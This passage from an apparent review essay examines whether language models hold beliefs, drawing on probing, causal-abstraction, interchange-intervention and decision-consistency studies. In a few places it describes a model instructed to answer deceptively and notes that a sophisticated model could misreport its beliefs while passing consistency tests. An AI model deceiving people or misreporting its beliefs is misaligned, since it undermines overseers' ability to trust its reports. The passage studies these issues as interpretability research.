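Coherence has the advantage that researchers can test for it without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so a model's credences in the two should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues built a method on this idea in 2022. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the method was fragile too, and they think this is because too many things besides belief are coherent.

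Richer tests exclude some of these. Suppose that out of 100 people in the building, 60 think the door is open, 60 think the lift is shut, and only 20 think both. Most people accept each sentence but most reject their conjunction, so a probe for "most people believe this" would fail a test that included conjunctions. But a probe for "this is true according to the caretaker's log" would pass every such test if the log were consistent.

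Even a representation that is accurate, coherent and uniform may have no effect on what the system does. The robot that always takes the detour could keep flawless records on every door in the building without ever using them to choose its route. Use alone doesn't make a state a belief either, since a state that simply turns the wheels left is used all the time.

### How a flexible map can find almost anything

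To test for use, researchers need a hypothesis about what the model does with the state, and causal abstraction is a formal way to specify and test one. The researchers write a small algorithm with an inner variable, such as one that computes whether the door is locked and then picks a route. They then take two descriptions of the corridor, one with the door open and one with it locked. When they run the algorithm on the first description but set the inner variable to its value from the second, the answer changes to "detour". They make the same swap in the network by copying over the activations they think correspond to the variable. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

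The corresponding part is rarely a single neuron. Researchers therefore train an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that turns the activations into a new set of coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and convert the result back into activations with $\phi^{-1}$.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that performs it. Their assumptions are fairly mild:

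- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Each input produces its own distinct activations at every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be lined up with the layers in order.
- The network gets the task right.

Roughly speaking, the map can identify each input from the activations it produces, calculate what the algorithm would do, and supply activations that make the network do the same, in which case the algorithm is in the map and not in the network.

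In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a flexible enough map, accuracy reached 100% even on models whose weights were still random. These models had learned nothing, so they couldn't have been running the algorithm. Similarly, a researcher free to choose any map could "find" the belief that the door is locked in almost any robot. Smolin and Wilder had the same problem when they tried to represent a belief as a single number, and they also had to restrict the rules that connect it to behaviour.

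Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps, which can only recombine the activations by weighted sums, helps a good deal. On the same task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. But they may miss anything the network stores in a more complicated form, and how often that happens is disputed. Sutter and colleagues cite work suggesting that some networks store concepts non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small networks that do so when they learn to repeat sequences, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear representation of this kind to produce its answers.

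Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a map can join two unrelated directions, one that only distinguishes inputs and one that only affects the output. For example, suppose the robot's network contains two numbers. The first is $+1$ for a red parcel and $-1$ for a blue one, but nothing uses it, so the parcel's colour has no effect on the route. The second is $+0.5$ when the door is open and $-0.5$ when it is locked, and the robot goes to the door whenever this number is positive.

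Now a researcher tests the diagonal direction $(1,1)$, which mixes the two numbers. The door is locked in both runs, so the blue-parcel run has the state $(-1,-0.5)$ and the red-parcel run has $(1,-0.5)$. The difference between them is $(2,0)$. Copying only the part of this difference that lies along the diagonal adds

$$\frac{(2,0)\cdot(1,1)}{2}\,(1,1)=(1,1)$$

to the blue-parcel state, which becomes $(0,\,0.5)$. The second number is now positive and the robot goes to the door. If the door is open and the researcher copies from a blue parcel to a red one, the robot takes the detour. The robot seems to take red parcels to the door and blue ones round the corridor, though it has never done so.

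Sutter and colleagues found such "parasite features" in language models doing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They conclude that matching the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be real.

The robot's makers could avoid this mistake by handing it a parcel of a different colour. They could also shift the network's activations along the colour direction alone, which would have no effect. When a suspected feature makes no difference in ordinary running, a successful swap should count for little. Running the same search on an untrained network helps to catch maps that are too flexible, as does testing the map on kinds of input it wasn't trained on. None of these checks is decisive, but each guards against one way in which the map could perform the computation instead of the network.

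### Information a network has but doesn't use

In some experiments, a network uses a piece of information in a different place from where researchers can best read it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model until it could count black shapes on a grid without mistakes on test images. The model keeps separate activations for each patch of the image and for one summary position, which produces the answer. Huang and Chang used probes to look for the total count and copied activations between images with different counts.

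In the middle layers, probes recovered the total poorly from the object patches. But when the researchers took a shape that was in both images and copied its activations from the two-object image to the one-object image, the answer changed from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes recovered the total from the same patches more than 90% of the time, but copying them had no effect. Probe accuracy would therefore have been a poor guide to which layer's patches affected the answer. Copying a whole patch transfers all the information in it, so the middle-layer result doesn't show exactly which information mattered.

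Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, looked at trials that a model got wrong. A typical prompt set one key to "apple", continued with a few hundred tokens of filler, set a second key to "banana", added more filler and asked for the first key. The model often answered with the wrong word. To describe such failures, Karim and colleagues define

$$I_{\text{avail}}=I(V;H),\qquad I_{\text{used}}=I(V;Y),$$

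where $V$ is the right answer, $H$ is the model's internal state just before it answers, and $Y$ is the word it picks from about 50 candidates. Since the model computes $Y$ from $H$, the second quantity can't be larger than the first. It isn't quite a measure of used information as an intervention would reveal it, and like any mutual information it would be just as high for a model that was wrong in a perfectly regular way.

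When a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, chose a wrong candidate, its last layer often still contained information about the right one. A linear probe on that layer recovered the right candidate 74% of the time, against about 2% for guessing, and 39% of the time with more filler. In a harder task, where one key received several values and the question was about the first, the probe succeeded 35% of the time, and 12% with more filler.

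When the researchers repeated the right pairing every 128 tokens, the model went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 at the longest distance where they tried this. This shows that the model could use the information when a copy was close by. But the repetition gave it a new copy, so the result doesn't show that it could ever have used the state the probe was reading.

A probe may also combine features that drive the model's behaviour with features that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told the model Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. They used a probe that separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, and a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into thousands of features, few of them active at once. They ranked the features by how closely they lined up with the probe, and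 again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12%.

Then they removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, removing features on only the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When they picked the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of answers, so the probe had found something the model used, but the probe's weights didn't show which features were responsible.

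It is less clear whether this something was a belief. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The model had answered "True" 710 times, so there were more of those answers to change, but a larger share of them changed too (12%, compared with 4% of "False" answers). If the features carried the belief that a statement is true, and the model used that belief to lie, removing them should have made "False" *less* common. They may be closer to an instruction to say "True". The model wasn't lying very consistently, so this isn't conclusive. A better test would be to remove the same features when the model is told to be honest. A belief should push the answer in opposite directions depending on whether the model is told to be honest or to deceive, while an instruction to say "True" should push it in the same direction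 in both cases.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked whether a probe could read a target variable and whether the model used it during the training of six Pythia language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. After 1,000 training steps, a probe could read the variable almost perfectly in all six models. The largest model's answers were still close to chance at that point and became good only at the end of training, 142,000 steps later. Xun also pushed the activations along the probe's direction and compared the effect with that of equally large pushes in random directions. The effects did not detectably differ in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. In four of the other five, all early in training, the push along the probe's direction moved the answer the wrong way.

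With 48 comparisons, about two would cross Xun's threshold by chance. For the two largest models, the measurement noise was larger than any effect found in the study, so the study could have missed a small real effect in them. If a probe can read a variable from a model that has barely begun training, the probe may be picking up something simple about the prompt's wording. Xun repeated the study on two models from another family and found the same pattern, but scored the replication as weak.

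A failed push doesn't show that the model ignores the information. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tried both pushing and erasing. They gave eight models causal questions whose prompts contradicted common sense, for instance by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. The models' yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 53% of the time. A linear probe trained only on commonsense questions recovered the answer the prompt supported in at least 96.9% of cases.

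The researchers compared one model's outputs for pairs of prompts with cause and effect swapped. Erasing the probed direction removed 96% of the difference between the outputs, while erasing a random direction removed none. Yet changing the amount of activation along the probed direction hardly affected the model's answers. Copying the whole state from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of the wrong answers, though copying so late in the network may simply carry over the other question's answer.

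Ding and Zhang say that the model contains the answer but doesn't express it. This doesn't mean the model believes smoking prevents lung cancer. A person can work out what the same prompt implies without believing what it says, and the probe may have detected the model doing something similar. If so, the model's mistake was to answer from its own beliefs when the question was about what the prompt supposed.

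### Belief Dominance

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, also use prompts that contradict what a model already knows. In one example, they tell the model that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then ask it for the capital of France. The model reasons in writing before giving a final answer. They count the representations of Paris and New York that form during this reasoning as competing beliefs, and the final answer as an action.

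They wanted to test one proposed indicator of consciousness, which requires agency guided by beliefs that the system updates by monitoring itself. They say they are not assessing whether the models are conscious. They avoided tying belief to truth because methods that do so have trouble separating what is true from what the model takes to be true.

To measure how strong a belief is, they take the activations $h_i^\ell$ at token $i$ and layer $\ell$ of the reasoning. They insert them into a separate run of the model in place of "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. They try this at several layers. If any of the continuations mentions Paris, the score $\psi(h_i^\ell,\text{Paris})$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Belief Dominance is the average score over the whole reasoning text $g$, which has $|g|$ tokens, and over all $L$ layers:

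$$\mathrm{BD}(g,b)=\frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_i\sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell,b).$$

If Paris turns up for half the states and New York for a fifth, the difference is 0.3 in favour of Paris. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used only the range of layers with the clearest signal and the positions where at least one of the two answers turned up.

They tested Gemma-3 27B and Llama-3.3 70B on questions the models answered correctly without interference. The table gives the median difference for each kind of prompt. The difference is positive when the model favours the right answer and negative when it favours the planted one.

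| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the wrong answer ("Ankara is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The wrong answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The wrong answer, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The wrong answer, from an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The wrong answer, with orders to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
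| The wrong answer, with orders to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The measure moved in sensible directions, and an encyclopedia shifted it more than a Reddit post did. It also tended to be positive when the model gave the right answer and negative when it gave the planted one. A second task, working out who "he" refers to in sentences like "Tom asked his son to drive so that he could sleep", showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

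To test whether dominance causes the answer, the researchers added a state that encoded the losing answer back in at every tenth token of the reasoning. In 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and which answer they were strengthening, the model's output scores shifted toward that answer relative to the other. The final answer didn't have to change for a case to count as a success, and an intervention with no systematic effect would succeed about half the time.

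To test self-monitoring, they showed the models 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant one of the answers had been, without explaining the labels, and asked them to label new questions. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time on factual questions, against 33% for guessing. On the pronoun task they were right 34% to 43% of the time, and Llama did no better than chance. Injecting the planted answer's state into factual questions raised the share that Gemma labelled "high" for that answer from 17% to 47%, which suggests that the labels depended partly on Gemma's internal state and not only on the wording.

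### Whether an active concept is a belief

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define beliefs as representations of concepts that emerge in response to an input. But a concept such as New York can't be true or false, while the claim that New York is the capital of France can. Under their definition, an active representation of New York counts as a belief even when the model is explaining why New York can't be the capital of France. They expect the averaging to smooth out brief mentions, including ones where the model is rejecting an idea, but it would help less if the rejection took up most of the reasoning.

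Some evidence suggests that the measure responds to more than mentions of the wrong answer. In Llama, a neutral mention lowered the median difference by 0.12, while stating the wrong answer as fact lowered it by 0.40. In Gemma, the figures were 0.11 and 0.80. But a false statement about the capital of France also gives a model more reason to discuss New York, whether or not the model agrees with it. None of the prompts denied the wrong answer. If "the capital of France is not New York" raised New York's score as much as the false statement did, the measure would be tracking the topic.

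The orders to trust the user required the model to treat what the user said as absolutely authoritative, regardless of what it knew. This raises a different problem, because a model that obeys may be doing what Bratman called acceptance, taking the user's claim as a premise for this conversation without changing its view of France. Gemma's score moved further under these orders than under any other prompt, so high dominance seems compatible with acceptance.

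The steering result supports the use criterion, since the states do affect the answer. But adding a New York state could simply prime the model to say "New York". Further questions would help to distinguish priming from belief. A model that had come to believe that New York was the capital of France should send someone there to visit the French parliament, but should be no more likely than before to answer "New York" when asked where the Golden Gate Bridge is. If New York appeared in both answers, the effect of steering would look like priming.

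In defence of Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the question supplies much of what is missing. Once someone has asked for the capital of France, a state for Paris can represent the proposition that Paris is the capital, just as a single number in the robot can represent that the door is open because of how the robot uses it in planning. But the state must be connected to that particular question.

Belief Dominance can't show this connection. Suppose a prompt asks where a painter was born and where she died. One model believes she was born in Paris and died in New York, and another believes the reverse. The concepts of Paris and New York could be equally active in both models throughout their reasoning, so the models would get the same two scores even though they answered both questions differently.

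## Whether attributing beliefs predicts what models do

An observer who can't find a belief inside a model can still check whether attributing one helps to predict what the model does. Smolin and Wilder tried this with yes-or-no questions whose answers the models couldn't be sure of. They asked each of nine models about the same case in 16 ways, inferred a single number for that case from some of the model's answers, and used it to predict the others. If a model acts as if it has a degree of belief about the case, that one number should be enough to predict its other answers.

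They took 500 cases from each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the question is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this game, most of the players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model reads what one player has seen of a game, and the question is whether a particular other player is a werewolf.
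- **Social science.** The model reads about a survey experiment with two conditions, and the question is whether the first produced a higher average result than the second.

Three of the 16 prompts asked how likely a "yes" was, as a number, on a five-point scale or as a range. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no further guidance, four stated a threshold, four offered a bet, and four said how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other. The last three kinds came in matching sets, which call for the same decision from someone who cares only about the average result. For example, a rule to screen if the chance of disease is at least 10% matches a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not, and a statement that missing a case is 9 times as bad as screening a healthy patient.

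### One number and sixteen answers

A single number could encode any set of answers if the observer could interpret it by any rule, so Smolin and Wilder require the probability of a "yes" to rise steadily with the number. If $z$ is the number for a case and $P_j$ is the probability that the model says yes to prompt $j$, then

$$\log\frac{P_j}{1-P_j}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0.$$

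The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ determine where the model switches from no to yes and how sharply. They are the same for every case, so the observer can't adjust them to fit a surprising answer. Smolin and Wilder also require the average reported probability to equal $z$, which puts $z$ on the same scale as the model's own reports.

The delivery robot example shows how much this rules out. Suppose someone offers the robot detours of 3, 5, 7 and 9 minutes on separate mornings, with the same evidence about the door each time. It should prefer the door when its credence that the door is open is above 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125 respectively. Its four choices could form 16 patterns, but only 5 fit some credence. A robot that went to the door to avoid a 5-minute detour but accepted a 7-minute one would fit none. By the same reasoning, 13 decisions made without any randomness could form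 at most 14 of the $2^{13}=8{,}192$ patterns. Real models answer partly at random, so other patterns do occur, but under the formula they can only count as noise.

Smolin and Wilder withheld all the decisions and predicted them from the three answers about likelihood, then withheld those answers and predicted them from the decisions. They scored the predictions by how often two cases were put in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible rising curve, made almost no difference. For the best models, a single reported probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

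A statistical program that had seen enough of a model's bets might predict its next bet without any talk of belief. So Smolin and Wilder also predicted decisions of a kind, or in a domain, that they had left out when fitting the formula. For this they used a shared rule in which the choice depends on how far $z$ is above the threshold $\tau$ that the prompt implies:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha+\beta\left(\log\frac{z}{1-z}-\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\right).$$

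Even when both the domain and the kind of decision were new, the predictions for the most capable models still ranked cases almost perfectly and explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. The predictions for weaker models were much less accurate than before. The result for the most capable models is the best evidence in the study that belief is a useful idea here, since a belief is supposed to carry over from one use to another. But in every decision a higher $z$ had to make "yes" more likely. A stronger change-of-goal test would include a decision where a higher $z$ makes "yes" less likely, such as whether to recruit the patient as a healthy volunteer.

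Every prompt also told the model to reason before answering. A model could therefore write that the chance of disease is about 12%, compare this with a threshold of 10%, and recommend screening. Its answers would agree with each other because it reached a similar estimate each time, whether or not it had a stored opinion about the patient. The predictions could therefore be accurate without showing that the model had such an opinion.

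The weaker models often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision under a stated threshold. This difference was mostly absent in the strongest models, which also came closest to the thresholds they were told to use. Since the weaker models still became more likely to act as $z$ rose, Smolin and Wilder suggest that they have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. A model may also be reluctant to bet because of what it wants, such as avoiding losses, and not because of what it believes.

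### Branching a model in the middle of its reasoning

The same weights can run many conversations at once, and each might reach a different opinion. To see how much these opinions differ, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each domain. For each case, each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning without being told to settle on a number. The researchers then restarted the model five times from the end of each piece and asked for a probability.

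Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different pieces, and about half of the variation within a case depended on which piece the model had written. In a second experiment, the researchers asked all 16 questions after each piece. They could usually predict a model's decisions better from probabilities it gave after the same reasoning than from probabilities it gave after different reasoning about the same case. The latter still predicted the decisions to some extent, so runs of one model share much of their opinion about a case and form the rest as they reason. An observer who wants to predict a particular run should therefore question that run, if possible, rather than a fresh copy.

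### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, estimated a model's beliefs from its activations and compared them with its actions. They had gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open-weight model, move around a text grid to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole grid but none of its earlier moves, reasoned in writing, and chose left, right, up or down. They analysed 3,194 of these decisions.

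Probes estimated the model's beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together these estimates gave a probability $q(s)$ for each possible state $s$ of the game. To estimate the model's preferences, Okcu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from choices. They looked for values under which the model's moves tended to lead to better states.

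Let $v(s,a)$ be the value of the state that move $a$ leads to from $s$, let $a_t$ be the move the model made, and let $\mathbb E_q$ be an average weighted by $q$. The belief-action gap is how much worse the model's move is than the best move it could have chosen given its decoded belief:

$$R=\max_a \mathbb E_q[v(s,a)]-\mathbb E_q[v(s,a_t)].$$

The value of perfect information is how much more the model could expect to gain if it knew the state before choosing:

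$$I=\mathbb E_q\!\left[\max_a v(s,a)\right]-\max_a \mathbb E_q[v(s,a)].$$

Their sum, $\Delta=R+I$, is the expected regret, which compares the model's move with the best move in each possible state.

Suppose the delivery robot has a credence of 0.8 that the door is open but takes the 6-minute detour. If it knew whether the door was open, it would average $0.8\times2+0.2\times6=2.8$ minutes. Without knowing, it would do best to go to the door, which averages 3.6 minutes. So its belief-action gap is $6-3.6=2.4$ minutes, and the value of perfect information is $3.6-2.8=0.8$ minutes. Its expected regret is the sum of the two, 3.2 minutes. A robot that went to the door would have no belief-action gap, but its expected regret would still be 0.8 minutes.

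Okcu and colleagues compared the moves the model made after reasoning with the moves it made when they forced it to choose straight away.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

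The model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better after reasoning, although those beliefs had become less precise. On states left out of training, the probe's best guess was within one step of the model's true location 95.5% of the time before reasoning but only 60.8% afterwards. Its accuracy about whether the door was open fell from 100% to 88.6%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the model's beliefs about its surroundings more precise.

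The loss of precision may have a simpler explanation. The probes used the last three tokens of the prompt before reasoning and the last three tokens of the reasoning afterwards. By the end of its reasoning, the model has usually chosen a move and can still look back at the grid, so it may have little need to keep its location in those last few positions. The loss of precision therefore needn't mean that the model became less certain of its location.

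The fall in the gap is also hard to interpret, because the values come from the same kind of behaviour the gap is meant to judge. Okcu and colleagues fitted one set of values to the moves before reasoning and another to the moves afterwards. On new states, the two sets predicted 29.2% and 45.2% of the moves respectively, where guessing among four directions would get 25%. Moves tend to look better when judged by values that fit them better, so part of the fall may come from the fit. The gap still fell when they varied how closely choices had to follow the values, but that doesn't remove this problem.

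They also have evidence that doesn't depend on the inferred values. In three cases the model moved into a wall, although it answered correctly when they asked it separately whether that direction was blocked. Three cases are only an illustration, and the question may have prompted the model to work out something it hadn't considered when it moved.

In another experiment, they interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In the decisions where they also asked about the current state, the preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with any answer about that state going from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Belief may still have played a part in the other changes. Someone planning a route on a map can change their mind several times without learning anything new about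 where they are, because they are still working out where each route leads.

Changing the text of the reasoning had a large effect. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to that move in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. Editing the activations had a much smaller effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than an equally large push in a random direction did. Replacing the whole state over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with the state from another decision produced the other decision's move 20.8% of the time.

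The researchers made these edits at a point where they could decode how *decided* the model was. The edits were meant to change its choice of move, not its view of the grid, so the weak results are little evidence of whether its beliefs about the grid guide it. The model could also still read the rest of its reasoning, which may have outweighed the edits. When the researchers gave it one grid with reasoning written about another decision, it favoured the move that went with the reasoning. Like Smolin and Wilder's branches, this suggests that much of what guides a reasoning model's answer is in the text it has already written.

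### Betting against a stated belief

Several studies have found models acting against the beliefs they report. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about future events. They then showed each model a prediction market's probability for each event and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. If the market's probability is 40% and the model's is 60%, the model should bet on the event. To maximise its average winnings, it should stake the maximum allowed. To maximise the average logarithm of its money, a more cautious goal, it should stake $(0.6-0.4)/(1-0.4)$, or a third.

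Working out the stake is hard, so Pal and colleagues also checked whether each bet was on the right side, whatever its size. No model got more than 79% right in any version of the test, and the GPT models often got fewer than half right. Most of the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin toss, so they weren't simply unable to follow the instructions.

A possible explanation is that the market's probability changed what the models believed. They gave their own estimates before they saw it, and the prompt said that the market was fair. A model that moved partway towards the market's probability should still bet on the same side, but bet less. But a model that fully accepted the market's probability would expect to gain nothing from either side, and might choose between them for an unrelated reason, such as a habit of betting on "no". Asking the models for a second estimate after showing them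 the market's probability would test this.

In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether they stuck to confident answers more often than to unconfident ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that models always stuck to their answers more often as their confidence rose, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. But the result could depend heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 when they measured confidence by how often it repeated an answer, and −0.89 when they used the probabilities it gave to tokens. The first measure has an advantage in this test because repeating an answer when asked again is similar to sticking to it when challenged.

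Pal and colleagues consider two explanations for these mismatches and think both are probably partly right. The measures may fail to capture the confidence a model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models decline to answer difficult questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost $\lambda$ points, and declining scored 0. With confidence $c$, answering is worthwhile when

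$$c-(1-c)\lambda\ge0,\quad\text{or}\quad c\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

If the penalty for a mistake is 10 points, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% confident. But the models hardly ever declined to answer, even when the penalty was 100. With penalties of 10 or more on a very hard exam, GPT-5 mini reported an average confidence of 67% but made the choice that fit its confidence only about a quarter of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Scores improved considerably when Wang and colleagues used the formula and the models' reported confidence to decide when to answer, so the reports contained useful information that the models weren't acting on. They suspect that the models have a strong tendency to answer regardless of the penalty. If so, the problem may be what the models have learned to aim for, and they might still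 act on their confidence when choosing between two answers.

### Knowing more than the report

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a way to compare a model's reported probabilities with its decisions without assuming its preferences. They ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, then apply two tests. The first is whether the decision gives any information about the truth that the reported probability doesn't. The second is whether the decisions shift consistently towards some actions as the reported probability rises.

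For example, suppose that on each of 100 mornings the delivery robot says there is a 70% chance that the door is open, and the door is open on 70 of them. Its reports match the overall frequency, but the door is open on 63 of the 70 mornings when the robot goes to it and on only 7 of the 30 when it takes the detour. The robot's route contains information about the door that its reports don't, so the robot fails the first test. The second test is needed because a robot that chose both its reports and its routes at random would pass the first.

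The tests allow almost any preferences about outcomes, as long as those preferences don't vary with the evidence. If they did, an observer could explain every choice without attributing any beliefs to the robot, by saying that it simply likes the door on mornings when the lamp is green. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, its reports and choices match those of some roughly rational agent that really has the reported beliefs. They point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

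They tried four models on four medical tasks in which a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, so the models' decisions contained information that their reports had left out. The amount was often small. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Nine combinations clearly passed the second test, one clearly failed, and the rest showed no clear trend.

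These tests check whether a model acts on its reported probabilities, not whether those probabilities have the coherence that Herrmann and Levinstein require. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model's probability for an illness equalled the average of the probabilities it gave for each possible value of an extra fact, weighted by how likely it thought each value was. The models often failed this check, including some that did well on the tests of their decisions.

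In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) compared what models say about people with how the models behave when role-playing those people. In the trust game, a player with $10 decides how much to send to a second player, who receives triple that amount and chooses how much to return. The researchers asked three models how traits such as age and education would affect the amount sent, then had them play the game as 50 characters with different traits.

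When the models estimated the amounts in dollars, the typical correlation between the predicted and actual order was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and zero for Llama 3.1 8B. The estimates also exaggerated how much the traits would matter. Including a model's own predictions in its instructions brought the two Llama models' behaviour closer to those predictions, but moved Gemma's further from them. In a repeated version of the game, the models usually predicted a character's moves less accurately the further ahead those moves were.

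This is weaker evidence about belief than the betting results, because the beliefs were about other people. A model could fail to apply them to a character and still act well on its beliefs about a patient or a door, just as an actor may know that misers hate spending money and still play one badly.

### Why the results differ

Differences between the models are part of the explanation. Mannekote and colleagues used models from 2024, and Pal and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, while Smolin and Wilder's strongest models were versions of GPT-5.6. Smolin and Wilder found that predictability rose with general ability. But greater ability probably isn't the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, which are newer than GPT-4o, still hardly ever declined to answer.

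The studies also use different standards of consistency. Suppose a model is told to recommend screening for anyone with more than a 10% chance of kidney disease, but does so only above about 40%. It estimates one patient's chance at 30% and doesn't recommend screening. The model could still do well in Smolin and Wilder's main test, which estimates the threshold from the model's behaviour, because its decisions are easy to predict from the probabilities it reports. Pal and colleagues or Wang and colleagues would count the same decision as a mismatch, since they compare each choice with what the reported probability and the instructions together require.

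A model that never declines to answer could also do well in Smolin and Wilder's test. Their ranking score compares only pairs of cases that the model treated differently, so a prompt that always gets the same answer can't lower the score. The model would still fail the responsiveness condition, because its choice to answer doesn't depend on its confidence.

The tasks and measures also differ. Whether a patient is ill is a fact independent of the model, whereas a model deciding whether to answer has to judge its own reliability and overcome a tendency to answer. Smolin and Wilder could combine several answers to infer a belief, while most of the other studies relied on one measure at a time. A noisy measure makes beliefs and choices look less connected than they are.

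So a strong model's stated probability can predict its decisions about a question in the world well but predict poorly whether it will risk giving a wrong answer. Anyone planning to rely on these probabilities should test them on the kind of decision they care about.

### What successful prediction is evidence of

For an interpretivist, Smolin and Wilder's results for the strongest models are direct evidence of belief, at least about patients, werewolves and experiments. The results also partly address the worry that Goldstein and Levinstein consider most serious, that small changes in a prompt can change what a model does. But an interpretivist like Dennett wants predictions about a wide range of behaviour, and 16 questions about one fact cover only a small part of what a believer might do with that fact.

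Interpretivists needn't conclude that a model lacks beliefs when its words and actions don't match. The models that bet against their own estimates were fairly consistent, choosing the same side about as often under the cautious goal as under the other, with correlations of around 85% to 90%. An interpreter could therefore attribute the beliefs that fit the bets and disregard the reported estimates. This would be justified only if the attributed beliefs also predicted something besides the bets, such as the advice the model would give a user about the same event.

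Interpretivists also disagree about what evidence an interpreter can use. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* explains that Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour, while Lewis's starts from all the physical facts about a system. Someone who follows Lewis can use Okcu and colleagues' probes as well as Smolin and Wilder's predictions.

For a representationalist, accurate prediction is only indirect evidence of belief. It suggests that a model's answers have a common cause, but that cause could be the patient's profile, which appears in every prompt, combined with a reliable way of reasoning about it. To show that the model has a belief, researchers would need to find a state that represents the patient's chance of disease and show that the model uses it in all of these decisions.

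Smolin and Wilder's thresholds would make a good test. Suppose researchers find a state that seems to represent an 8% chance of disease, and edit it to represent 15%. A model that follows its instructions should start recommending screening at the 10% threshold. It should still recommend screening at 5%, but not at 20% or 33%. If the edit made the model recommend screening at every threshold, the state would be closer to an instruction to recommend screening than to a belief about the patient.

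## Keeping, replacing or dropping the word belief

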